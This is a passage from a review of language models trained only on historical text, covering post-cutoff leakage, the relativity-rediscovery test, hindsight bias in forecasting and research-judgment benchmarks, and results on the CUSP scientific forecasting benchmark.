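For *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve larger models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the date a crawler fetched them. A page fetched in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s, but it can't contain anything from 2016.

Other groups have used much earlier cutoffs. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. Works from 1931 onward were still under copyright in the United States. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM from text published between 1700 and 1913, almost all of it books from Harvard's library. They also describe Ranke-4B, a family of models by a team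 of economic historians, and GPT-1900, whose developer wanted to see whether it could rediscover modern physics.

| Model | Cutoff | Weights | Training text | HellaSwag score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, chat version | Yearly, 1999 to 2024 | Roughly 1.5 billion | About 70 billion tokens | 41% (2024 version) |
| DatedGPT, chat version | Yearly, 2013 to 2024 | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion tokens each | 47% (2013) to 54% (2024) |
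| talkie | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 50% |
| Ranke-4B | Several, 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Not tested |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, read 2.6 times | 36% |
| GPT-1900 | Before 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens | 32% |

HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick which of four endings best completes a description of an everyday scene, so guessing scores 25%. Yan and colleagues tested the first two models, and Luo and colleagues tested the others. The two sets of scores are roughly comparable, since GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.55 billion weights, scored 51% in the first study and 49% in the second. Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, scored 66%.

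### Finding leaks

Text written after the cutoff can slip into the training data, so developers test their models on later events. He et al. had each version of ChronoBERT fill in the name of the president inaugurated after each of six elections between 1992 and 2024. No version named a first-term president who was elected after its cutoff. This is poor evidence that the 1999 version contains no later text, because it answered "Roosevelt" even for 1992. A model that can't name Bill Clinton might not name George W. Bush either, even if later text had leaked in.

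Another check measures how well a model predicts each word in descriptions of events. Yan and colleagues found that company news became steadily harder for the 2020 version of DatedGPT to predict from 2020 onwards. Luo and colleagues tested models on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, and found that events became harder for the vintage models to predict from around their own cutoffs, but not for Llama 3.1. These averages show that most later text is missing from the training data, but a few stray later documents would hardly change them.

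Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models to explain particular events and give the year. The chat version of talkie gave the right year and correct details for 34.5% of 719 events before its cutoff and for none of 1,025 later ones. Regardless of the year it gave, its details were correct for 53.3% of the earlier events and 0.9% (about nine) of the later ones. If leaked events were as easy to recall as earlier ones, about 1.7% of later events would have leaked into the training data. The true share could be higher, because an event that appears in one stray document is hard to recall, or lower, because a model can sometimes guess correct details from the question.

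A clean result on such a test doesn't rule out leaks. When Levine and colleagues asked talkie who was president in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed three New Deal laws, although it gave the wrong years for two of them. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report on a *Nature* feature, 张 (2026) adds that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to an error in how they used library catalogues. For a journal or other series, the catalogue date may be the year the series began. A volume from the 1960s could therefore pass the filter if the series began before 1913. Scientific journals are series, so this error would be especially damaging in a collection meant to test research judgment.

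*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a more thorough search for leaks, in 3.1 billion words of Polish published from 1800 to 1918. The documents included 13 scans from a lending collection of modern editions, none of which had a suspicious catalogue date. Searching for modern words and years found other leaks but also raised false alarms. For example, "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, a loan from 1908 ran until 1968, and scanning software had turned the year 1289 into 1989. Translations were another problem, since a library may file a 1930s translation under the date of the original. Kocur estimates that post-1918 text from one source, a literary library, still makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the collection.

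Teaching a vintage model to answer questions can introduce further leaks, because most examples of good answers come from living people or modern models. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 screened modern examples and rejected any that mentioned something unknown or unimportant before 2000. About 425,000 passed. None of the resulting ChronoGPT models named a future president, but the examples still reflected a modern style and modern ideas of what makes a good answer. Yan and colleagues and Luo and colleagues allowed answers to contain only words from a document of the right period, plus common words such as "the" and "because". This rule is much stricter, but Yan and colleagues used a modern model to turn the documents into questions and answers, and that model could still choose facts that later proved important.

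Evans accepts that some leakage is unavoidable because old text survives selectively. A few stray documents are probably tolerable in a backtest of research, since a single planted document had only a small effect in Zhang and Stadie's experiment.

### Why the clean models are weak

None of these models is nearly capable enough to judge research. The DatedGPT models that Yan and colleagues describe in detail scored 23% to 24% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects on which guessing scores 25%. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 28% and talkie 36%, compared with 52% for Qwen3-4B. DatedGPT's 2016 version has a ten-year clean window, so a tester could ask it the question about the two Transformer-era papers without risk of recall, but its answer would probably be little better than a guess.

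For recent cutoffs, the main obstacle is money. DatedGPT's average across seven tests rose only from 39.4 to 41.8 between the 2013 and 2024 versions, so an earlier cutoff lowered performance only slightly at that model size. The chat versions of ChronoGPT also differed little by cutoff. A language model judging their answers against those of Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat chose the 1999 version's only 12.6% of the time and the 2024 version's just 16.8%. He et al. attribute the low win rates mainly to the amount of training text, since the Qwen model was trained on about 31 times as much. Evans points out that most of the best text for science and forecasting, including papers, statistics and encyclopedias, already existed by 2021. Even for a 1990 cutoff, the missing text is mostly casual web pages and social media.

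Text from before the web is scarce. Evans says that a state-of-the-art model might need 50 trillion words, and talkie's 260 billion tokens are about half a percent of that. Old text is also harder to read. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a model of the same design, trained with the same amount of computation on the modern web. On average talkie did worse, but it did about as well on basic language and arithmetic. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The researchers suspect that errors in scanned text and differences in subject matter explain the rest.

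Modern software could transcribe the scans more accurately. But Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) explain in *Time Machine Experiments* that talkie's builders avoided modern image-reading models because these models can insert present-day facts into an old page. Levine and colleagues are developing transcription software for historical text.

Standard tests also make vintage models look weaker than they are. Luo and colleagues had a modern model rewrite everyday HellaSwag scenes in the style of the 1800s, changing "baking cookies" to "baking biscuits at the hearth", for example. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. On the rewritten scenes, Qwen3-4B scored less than two points higher than talkie. A backtest that describes old research in modern terms would put a vintage model at a similar disadvantage.

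A weak clean model can still serve as a control for a contaminated one of the same design. Yan and colleagues had DatedGPT rate news headlines as good or bad for a company's shares. When they gave each year's headlines to the previous year's version, a rating one standard deviation higher predicted a 0.283% higher return the next day. When the 2024 version rated all the headlines, the figure was 0.330%. But the advantage of later knowledge may depend on the task and the model. In a study by He and colleagues, the trading results of ChronoBERT and Llama 3.1 did not differ significantly.

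### Getting more from old text

Evans proposes several ways to build better vintage models. Where text is scarce, a developer could have a language model paraphrase old documents. A modern model might add later knowledge, so Evans suggests first training a weak model on clean text from before 1900, then using its paraphrases to train a better one.

Nobody seems to have used this method to pretrain a vintage model, but Luo and colleagues used a small version of it for chat training. They taught TypewriterLM to write questions answered by passages from old documents, then kept 287,860 of the question-and-passage pairs. The data was not entirely free of modern influence, because Claude Opus wrote the first 1,000 questions and a modern model selected the final pairs. Training on the enlarged set raised the share of past events that the model could date and explain from 0.9% to 6.2%. Paraphrasing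 can help a model learn what is in its sources, but it can't supply facts that the sources lack. Evans notes that much of the practical engineering knowledge of 1800 was never written down in manuals, and suggests recovering some of it from pictures of old machines and buildings.

A simpler approach is to train on the same text repeatedly. ChronoBERT's 1999 version was trained on its seven billion tokens about 70 times. But in Kocur's experiments, making the model larger helped about twice as much as a second pass over the text. Kocur's three Polish models cost only about $104 to train, though the largest had 349 million weights.

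Evans suggests reducing the compute needed for a yearly series by training one model on text in date order. When the training text reaches the end of 2021, for example, the developer saves a copy and trains it further on text up to 2021, while the original continues to 2024. Songrun He and colleagues tried the first part of this method, training each year's ChronoBERT by continuing from the previous year's. All 26 versions together required about 525 billion tokens of training, compared with about 12 trillion if each had been given its own run of 460 billion. The team didn't train the saved copies further on old text, except to turn some of the ChronoGPT copies into chat models.

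Evans warns that training in date order may produce slightly worse models, because the kind of text changes over time. ChronoBERT's scores don't show a decline, but He and colleagues had no separately trained models to compare it with. Yan and colleagues trained every DatedGPT model from scratch, which took about 2,000 hours per model on a single advanced chip.

Evans's cheapest proposal is to train a single model on everything up to the present, with a date on every document, and then ask it to answer as of a particular year. Kocur cites a 2022 study that did something similar to retrieve the right fact for each year, whereas a backtest has to hide all later facts. Evans says that such a model could be contaminated and would not be a true vintage model. The experiments described earlier found that telling ordinary models to ignore later knowledge works poorly, and nobody seems to have shown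 that dating the training text would solve the problem.

A vintage model could also pass some of its reasoning or experiments to a modern one, as long as the modern model's answers contain nothing from after the cutoff. This is easier to check for a calculation than for advice on whether an idea is promising, so delegating helps least with the judgment that the tester wants to measure.

The remaining option is to collect more old text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They hoped to release a GPT-3-level model in summer 2026, but apparently haven't yet.

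### Rediscovering relativity

The most ambitious use of a vintage model is to ask it for a discovery that people made after its cutoff. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version as a test of artificial general intelligence at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a model only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Hawkins (2025) had made a similar proposal for research in general in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, and insisted that the cutoff apply to fine-tuning as well as pretraining.

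The choice of 1911 makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein had published the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, in 1907. A cutoff at the end of 1911 would also include his paper predicting that gravity bends light. The model would still have to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time and find the equations, which took Einstein until 1915. It would also need to read German, but talkie and TypewriterLM were trained mainly on English text.

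Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made the most direct attempt so far in the Machina Mirabilis project, which uses GPT-1900. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes how the model was trained first on general text, then on physics texts, and then by reinforcement learning on observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which leads to the equivalence principle.

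According to 张, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. Most of its answers failed, imitating the language of old physics without connecting the observations, even though the model had considerable help. The lift experiment gave it a central idea of general relativity. Luo and colleagues report that its chat training used answers written by modern models, and *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* says that the standard version's training text included some post-1900 material. Hla has since built versions without that material.

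Researchers have attempted less with other vintage models. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether talkie could arrive at inventions such as the helicopter in a 1935 patent or Alan Turing's 1936 account of computing machines, but report no attempts. They did test whether models trained on text from before 1931 could learn to write computer programs from a few examples. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, one model produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The models' other correct programs were all similarly small changes or single lines.

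In *LLMs can’t jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that size is not the only difficulty. He accepts that a language model could work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but says it could not have come up with them, because Einstein had too few observations to generalise from and nobody can deduce a theory's starting assumptions. Zahavy thinks AI systems need simulations of the physical world to come up with such assumptions.

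The 1911 test can't settle the question, because the training text would already include Einstein's leap to the equivalence principle. A cutoff before 1907 would be better. Hla's *GPT-1905* has such a cutoff and was trained on about 40 billion tokens, but with 3.29 billion weights it is probably too small for us to conclude much from its failure. Much larger models have made original discoveries in mathematics. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers the disproof a real conceptual advance, though one that combined ideas already in the literature. Those larger models were trained on text up to the present, and nobody has enough text from before 1907 to train one of similar ability.

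Invented physics avoids this shortage, because no training text contains the answer. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws, alongside historical tests like Hassabis's. If a system discovers the laws of invented worlds, or rediscovers relativity from old text, but still finds no comparable theory of the real world, the obstacle may be that the remaining theories are too complicated or too hard to test. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) breaks the historical path from observations to theories into four steps, so testers can see where a model fails.

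Even a successful rediscovery would be only indirect evidence of research judgment, because the researchers choose the problem for the model, and their choice hints that a solution exists. Einstein had to decide that gravity was worth years of work, and Max Planck reportedly advised him against it. To test that kind of decision, researchers would have to show a model with a 1911 cutoff the problems physicists were then arguing about, including those that led nowhere, and ask which ones deserved the effort.

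## Test questions chosen with hindsight

The person who writes a test for a vintage model usually knows how the scientific question turned out. The fourth premise, that the test questions resemble real choices, can therefore fail even if the model has had no access to anything from after the as-of date. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways for later information to reach a forecaster, through the data it receives during the test and through the text it was trained on. A tester's hindsight is separate from both, so excluding later information from the archive and the model does not remove it.

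This hindsight can help a model in four ways. A question may be gradable today only if one particular answer is right. The tester may ask only about episodes that became famous. The question may describe the problem in a way nobody had thought of at the time. The wrong answers may have been invented later and look less real than the right one.

### Questions with only one gradable answer

Paleka and colleagues illustrate the grading problem with a time traveller. Someone from 2035 asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because if nobody had found any by 2035, the traveller couldn't yet know the result. Similarly, it was reasonable in 2021 to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, but a model given this question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

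Testers can easily choose questions with hindsight when they ask about research milestones. Suppose a tester in December 2026 asks, as of June 2017, whether the Transformer paper will have 10,000 citations by June 2030. The tester can grade this question only because the paper has already passed 10,000. A question about a paper with 6,000 citations can't be in the test, because that paper still has more than three years to reach 10,000. The answer to every gradable question of this kind is therefore yes.

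Paleka and colleagues found the same fault in published test sets. Halawi and colleagues had collected forecasting-site questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, but did not remove those with much later deadlines, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of their questions had resolved early, so answering them required no forecasting. In another set, PROPHET, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew they had resolved by August 2024.

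Even a small share of such questions can distort results. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, examined 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions, 35 of which had deadlines that had not yet passed. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. Good forecasters' probabilities would therefore look slightly too low, and a model trained on the full set would learn to overestimate how likely events are.

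### Episodes that became famous

Picking cases from textbooks and modern histories creates a problem related to survivorship bias in investing. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) warns that programs that choose subjects by the amount of news about them rarely write questions about bankrupt companies. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that closes early in 2025. In 2024 it would have been reasonable to ask about its revenue for the third quarter of 2025. The right answer is zero, but a program that writes questions from 2025 news is unlikely to produce that question.

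The selection rule can also use information from the test period directly. According to *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026), the developers of a trading system called FinCon considered only shares with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined. News coverage during the test period therefore affected which companies were included. Nobody has estimated how much this changed the system's returns.

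In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, for example, Mao (2026) compared several ways of writing questions about the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system, using papers published up to the end of 2020. A language model then judged whether papers from 2021 to 2026 had answered the questions. One method asked whether the conclusions of the most-cited papers would hold up. Later work answered 26% of its 125 questions, compared with 11% for similar questions about papers picked at random. Two human graders hardly agreed on such judgments, so the difference between the methods is more informative than either percentage.

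Some of that difference may come from hindsight. Mao took the citation counts from a current database, so they included citations from after 2020. A paper may have made the list because researchers spent the next few years disputing it. The method also picked four conclusions that later work overturned, while random selection picked none. Mao notes that such controversies would have raised the papers' citation counts.

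Models are also most likely to remember famous episodes. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a language model had to say which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence. One of the five episodes was about whether dark energy or grey dust makes distant supernovae look faint. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials when it saw the real names, but in only 48% when neutral labels replaced them, about the same as guessing (50%). Memory is the obvious explanation, but the names themselves may also have contained clues, because they raised accuracy from 25% to 83% on two episodes that the researchers had constructed as controls.

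### Wording from after the discovery

A question can also contain part of the discovery, as the 1911 relativity test does by telling the model which puzzle to work on. Bilder's rule against using later terms doesn't prevent this. A tester could ask, as of May 2017, whether a network can translate using attention alone. Every word in that question was in use at the time, but the question contains the main idea of the Transformer paper, which appeared the following month. The researchers had to think of removing everything except attention before they could test whether it worked.

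Questions based on later reports often include too much detail. Dai and colleagues had a language model turn news articles into forecasting questions. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this before it happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the questions in the set are like this, though they acknowledge that the estimate is subjective.

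These questions reward forecasters for recognising where a question came from, which is the wrong skill. If a forecaster doesn't know that a question came from a news article, the sensible forecast for such a specific event is almost certainly no. But news articles mostly cover things that happened, so a forecaster who realises the source should lean towards yes. A program that turned the findings of later papers into questions would create the same problem, because papers mostly report experiments that worked.

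Even careful editing can introduce hindsight. One of Mao's questions was about the planet HD 209458 b. A 2017 study had found surprisingly little water in its atmosphere, and the original question assumed this finding was correct. Before the test, editors changed the question to ask whether the low figure was real or a product of the analysis. Three later studies indicated that it was a product of the analysis, and Mao presents this as the main success of the pilot test. The change improved the question, and a good editor could have made it in 2020. But these editors knew the later literature, and Mao accepts that a test on past cases can't fully exclude its influence.

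Automatic checks catch only the most obvious leaks. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* used a language model to look for the answer in each question's background and grading rules and rewrite any part that gave it away, but the model's instructions covered only direct mentions of the answer. A check like this would not flag the question about attention, because the choice to ask it is what gives the answer away.

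### Invented alternatives

A multiple-choice question needs wrong answers, but the historical record contains only the right one. If someone writes the wrong answers afterwards, the right one may stand out because of its style or level of detail.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether a model could find such clues without doing any forecasting. They used DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, which was too old to have been trained on text about the events. They trained it on earlier questions from each set, tested it on later ones, and gave it no news articles. It got more than 80% of Dai and colleagues' yes-or-no questions right, compared with 50% for guessing, and up to 80% of the four-choice questions, compared with 25% for guessing. When Paleka and colleagues produced new four-choice questions with a newer language model and better instructions, DeBERTa still got 55% right.

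DeBERTa did much worse on questions that people had written before the events, scoring 55% on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold, another forecasting site. The experiment doesn't show which clues DeBERTa used, and excessive detail in the questions probably helped as much as unconvincing alternatives. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that such clues inflated the published scores of forecasting systems. But training on questions that contain such clues would encourage a model to use them, since it would be rewarded for right answers however it reached them.

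A partial remedy is to alter some questions slightly so that the opposite answer is correct. This prevents a model from scoring well by always saying yes, but Paleka and colleagues found that the questions remained far too specific. Tests of research judgment can avoid invented alternatives by comparing real papers, as Scientific Judge and Zhu and colleagues' benchmark do, but the way these two select pairs causes a different problem.

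### Clear winners and the missing middle

Where labels are based on counts, both benchmarks keep only pairs with a large gap. The main test in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, for example, requires a difference of at least 32 citations. This makes the labels more reliable, because a few stray citations can't reverse them, but it excludes the close cases that a funding panel has to decide.

Many pairs of papers have similar citation counts. *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025) gives figures for ISCA 2017, a computer architecture conference. Ten papers, or 18% of the total, received 75% of the citations over seven years. About 70% of the papers had fewer than 30 citations after four years. In about half of random pairs drawn at that point (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%), both papers would have fewer than 30 citations, so their counts could not differ by 32.

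Pairs also make successes look far more common than they are, since every pair contains a winner. Suppose that only 1 idea in 100 is a hit, and a judge is right about 80% of hits and 80% of misses. Among 10,000 ideas there are 100 hits and 9,900 misses. The judge picks 80 of the hits but also 1,980 of the misses, so only 80 of its 2,060 picks, or 3.9%, are hits. The general formula is

share of picks that are hits = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

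where π is the share of ideas that are hits, s is the share of hits the judge picks, and f is the share of misses it picks by mistake. With s = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the results are:

| Hits among all ideas | Hits among the judge's picks |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in a set of pairs | 80% |
| 1 in 10 | 31% |
| 1 in 20 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% |

The judge is still useful, since only 1% of random picks would be hits. But a laboratory that tried all the judge's picks would run about 25 projects for every success. For half of the picks to be hits, the judge would have to pick only about 0.8% of the misses instead of 20%, while still finding 80% of the hits.

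A judge with 80% accuracy on pairs of one hit and one miss is weaker than the one in this example. If its scores for hits and misses follow bell curves of equal width, that accuracy corresponds to classifying about 72% of hits and 72% of misses correctly, and only about 2.6% of its picks would be hits.

Being more selective helps a great deal. Under the same assumption, if the original judge picked only the highest-scoring 1% of ideas, about 23% of them would be hits, but it would miss more than three quarters of all hits. That may be acceptable to a laboratory that can run only a few projects, but not to a funder that doesn't want to miss good ideas.

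Li and Jacobson tested their citation predictor under more realistic conditions. They ranked 62,555 papers, nearly everything posted on arXiv between 1 January and 9 April 2024, and counted the 5% with the most citations after two years as hits. They scored the ranking by average precision, which is calculated by taking the share of hits among the papers down to each hit, then averaging those shares. A random ranking would score about 0.05. GPT-4o scored 0.179 without special training, and the trained predictor scored 0.426. The trained predictor did much better than chance, but on average about 57% of the papers down to each hit were still misses.

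### Choosing questions without hindsight

Including every paper from a period, as Li and Jacobson did, prevents a tester from choosing only famous papers or clear winners. But hits are rare, so the test needs many papers, which is expensive when each judgment requires a long run by an AI agent. If 1% of papers are hits, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about ten. If the judge finds eight of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

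It takes less work to sample hits and misses separately, measure the judge's accuracy on each, and use the formula above to calculate how it would do at the real hit rate. Both samples must be random and include the close cases. This approach still covers only published papers. Ideas that nobody pursued have no known outcome, and *HindSight* (2026), which scores generated ideas by the impact of later papers that match them, gives an idea zero if no later paper matches it.

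Questions written at the time avoid hindsight in their wording, but they are surprisingly rare. Mao searched 4,040 abstracts from before 2021 for explicit open questions and found 49. Later work answered 22% of these, twice the rate for questions about random papers, though with so few questions the true rate could be as low as 12%. Full papers, grant applications and conference discussions would provide more questions, but many of these sources are private or lost.

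Researchers' judgments from the time are another source. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), authors who had submitted several papers to the same conference ranked their own submissions. Twenty-two of these papers later received more than 150 citations, and their authors had ranked 17 of them first. This is impressive, though an author with only two submissions has an even chance of ranking the right one first by luck. The rankings also cover papers that did badly, which historical accounts usually leave out. But they compare only finished papers by the same author, whereas a funding panel has to compare proposals from different people.

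A tester can select a question with hindsight even if it was written before the outcome was known. People wrote the flawed questions in Halawi and colleagues' set and in PROPHET in advance, on forecasting platforms. The developers introduced the flaw later by keeping only the questions that had resolved.

Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a question only if the tester could have confirmed any of its possible answers by now. Lehmann's version drops every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if the answer is already known. The question about 10,000 citations by June 2030 fails this test, but it would pass with a deadline of June 2022. The comparison of the two 2017 papers also passes, because their citation counts for June 2022 are available whichever paper has more. The rule is easy to apply and fully solves the grading problem, but it leaves fewer long-term questions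 and doesn't address fame, wording or invented alternatives.

A tester can look for clues in the wording by giving a model the question without the evidence, as Paleka and colleagues did with DeBERTa. A score well above chance suggests that the wording hints at the answers, but a score near chance doesn't rule this out, because a more capable model might find clues that DeBERTa missed. However, a more capable model may also answer correctly from memory or from sound general knowledge. For pairs of papers, the abstracts are both the question and the evidence, so a tester could instead remove the ideas and leave only features such as length, writing style and the number of technical terms.

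Mao's questions about random papers are a useful baseline for systems that write their own questions. When Mao asked GPT-4.1 for the most valuable open questions in the field, later papers addressed 96% of them at least in part and answered 15%. For the questions about random papers, the figures were 73% and 11%, and the difference between 15% and 11% was not significant. GPT-4.1 had mostly written broad questions on active topics, which later papers were almost certain to address in part but seldom answered.

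Mao also checked whether the grader was too lenient by giving it papers retrieved for a different question. It still reported at least some progress on 18 of 90 questions, compared with 67 when given the right papers. It made this error most often on vague questions, such as whether a well-known conclusion would hold up, and least often on questions that named a specific planet and a specific disagreement in the earlier literature.

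## Whether skill on past cases carries into an open future

The fifth premise is that a skill learned from finished research also works on research whose results nobody has yet. A judge can do well on fairly chosen questions about past research, with an accurate old record and no memory of the outcomes, and still not help a laboratory choose its next project.

### What "the future" means in these tests

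Researchers use "the future" for three kinds of outcome. The first are outcomes that came after the model's training cutoff. The model can't remember them, but the people who built the test may have known them when choosing and wording the questions. The second are also unknown to the people who built the test, for example, if a laboratory withholds its measurements while another group writes the questions. The third have not happened yet, so nobody can leak them or choose questions based on them.

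Nearly all the evidence about research judgment, including Scientific Judge's results on papers from 2025, concerns outcomes that were already known and were, at best, missing from the model's training data. Prediction-market questions come a little closer to testing an open future because people write them before the event, but researchers usually choose which ones to keep after they have resolved. When it was published, *Proof of Time* included ungraded forecasts of the next year's scores on AI benchmarks.

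A test may be called "prospective" even when its outcomes were measured before the tasks were written. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents descriptions of laboratory experiments and had them rank candidates by result, such as 13 versions of a chemical reaction by yield. Sixteen tasks came from unpublished experiments, so no model could have read the results. Twelve of the thirteen combinations of model and settings ranked the candidates in these tasks significantly better than chance. Tu and colleagues call the outcomes prospective, but experts designed the tasks from measurements they already had. The experts did choose the experiments without looking at any model's scores.

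The agents' skill varied widely from one question to another. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0, all thirteen combinations scored at least 0.89 when ranking ten electrolyte solutions by how well they conduct electricity. None scored above 0.07 when ranking such solutions by the range of voltages they can withstand. On another 100 tasks, taken from published papers, the agents' rankings agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). A laboratory that gets the same answer from several models should therefore not treat their answers as independent opinions.

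### CUSP

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can anticipate scientific advances. Its benchmark, CUSP, has 17,429 questions about 4,760 events from January 2024 to March 2026, drawn from *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell*, lists of popular AI papers and AI leaderboards. Each question requires a model to do one of four things: predict whether an advance will happen by a given date, choose which of four mechanisms will make it possible, describe how it would solve the problem itself, or predict when the advance will appear.

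One event was a December 2025 finding about the mu opioid receptor, the target of morphine. Certain compounds made morphine and fentanyl relieve pain better in mice without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 predicted that nobody would show this by December 2025, chose the wrong mechanism, and gave November 2029 as the date of the finding.

The table gives results for events after each model's training cutoff.

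| Model | Cutoff | Right mechanism | Whether it would happen | Own solution, out of 10 | Median date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 79.2% | 49.1% | 5.04 | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 69.9% | 52.6% | 4.02 | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 58.9% | 48.0% | 4.18 | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 53.0% | 51.9% | 3.26 | 26 months late |
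| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 46.6% | 52.6% | 3.86 | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 43.4% | 45.3% | 3.49 | 4 months late |

Every model did well at identifying the right mechanism, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. In predicting whether an advance would happen, no model matched the 57% accuracy of always answering no. The models were also overconfident. Across all the yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 reported an average confidence of 70% but was right half the time.

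Part of the poor yes-or-no result comes from how Wu and colleagues made the questions. The 2,755 questions with the answer yes restate a published finding. For the 3,656 with the answer no, a language model altered a finding, for example by raising a material's shielding against electromagnetic interference from 70 to 75 decibels. Both kinds are so specific that a careful forecaster who didn't know where they came from would answer no to nearly all of them and score about 57%. To do better, a model has to tell real details from altered ones, such as 70 decibels from 75, which a funding panel seldom needs to do.

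Some of the altered claims may also be true, because the validators checked them only against the original paper's abstract. One abstract reported that interactions between metal atoms dominate the behaviour of certain catalysts. The altered version added that this holds for particles smaller than 2 nanometres, a size the abstract never mentions. The official answer for the altered version is no, although the abstract doesn't rule it out.

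GPT-5.4 scored about 50% even on events from before its cutoff, which it could have read about in training. When Wu and colleagues let it search the web freely on a sample of 500 events, it found the right mechanism 95.6% of the time but got only 59.9% of the yes-or-no questions right. Because the answers were available, such a low score can't mainly reflect an inability to forecast. GPT-4o reached 77.9% with the same search access, so most of the labels are probably sound, and GPT-5.4 often overlooked the altered detail.

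Given the same earlier documents, people correctly answered 73.0% of yes-or-no questions about 100 AI events, while GPT-4o answered 52.5%. People also got 67.0% of the mechanisms right, compared with 40.0% for the model. The questions are therefore answerable to some extent. However, many of the events had already happened when the participants joined. They skipped any event they recognised, but that doesn't remove what they had already learned about the field's direction.

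The 79.2% for mechanisms probably overstates skill, because a language model wrote the wrong options afterwards and invented alternatives can be easy to spot. When GPT-5.4 had to propose a method without any options, it scored only 3.3 out of 10 for closeness to the one that worked, which on the grading scale means roughly the right area without the key specifics. GPT-4o scored 2.2. The score for technical detail rose from 2.9 for GPT-4o to 6.2 for GPT-5.4, so the newer model's proposals were much more detailed but only slightly closer to what succeeded. Another language model did the grading, and its scores correlated at only 0.34 with people's on 60 answers. Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5.4, the newest of the six.

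Wu and colleagues' detailed results for events after a model's cutoff don't support their conclusion that giving models more of the earlier literature consistently improves forecasts. With access to earlier web pages, GPT-5.4's yes-or-no accuracy on the 123 sampled events after its cutoff went from 53% to 49%, and its mechanism accuracy went from 82% to 77%. Neither difference was significant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed, while DeepSeek R1 improved from 57% to 64% on mechanisms. The clearest gains were on events before a model's cutoff, where the permitted pages could include reports of the advance itself.

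The late dates are also partly a result of how the test selects events. CUSP contains only advances that had happened by March 2026, so every event after GPT-5.4's cutoff falls within seven months of it. Suppose a forecaster correctly expects a certain kind of advance to take three years on average. Only the few that arrive within seven months enter the test, and on those the forecaster looks far too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues point out that always giving the average date of the later events would beat every model, but nobody could have known that average beforehand.

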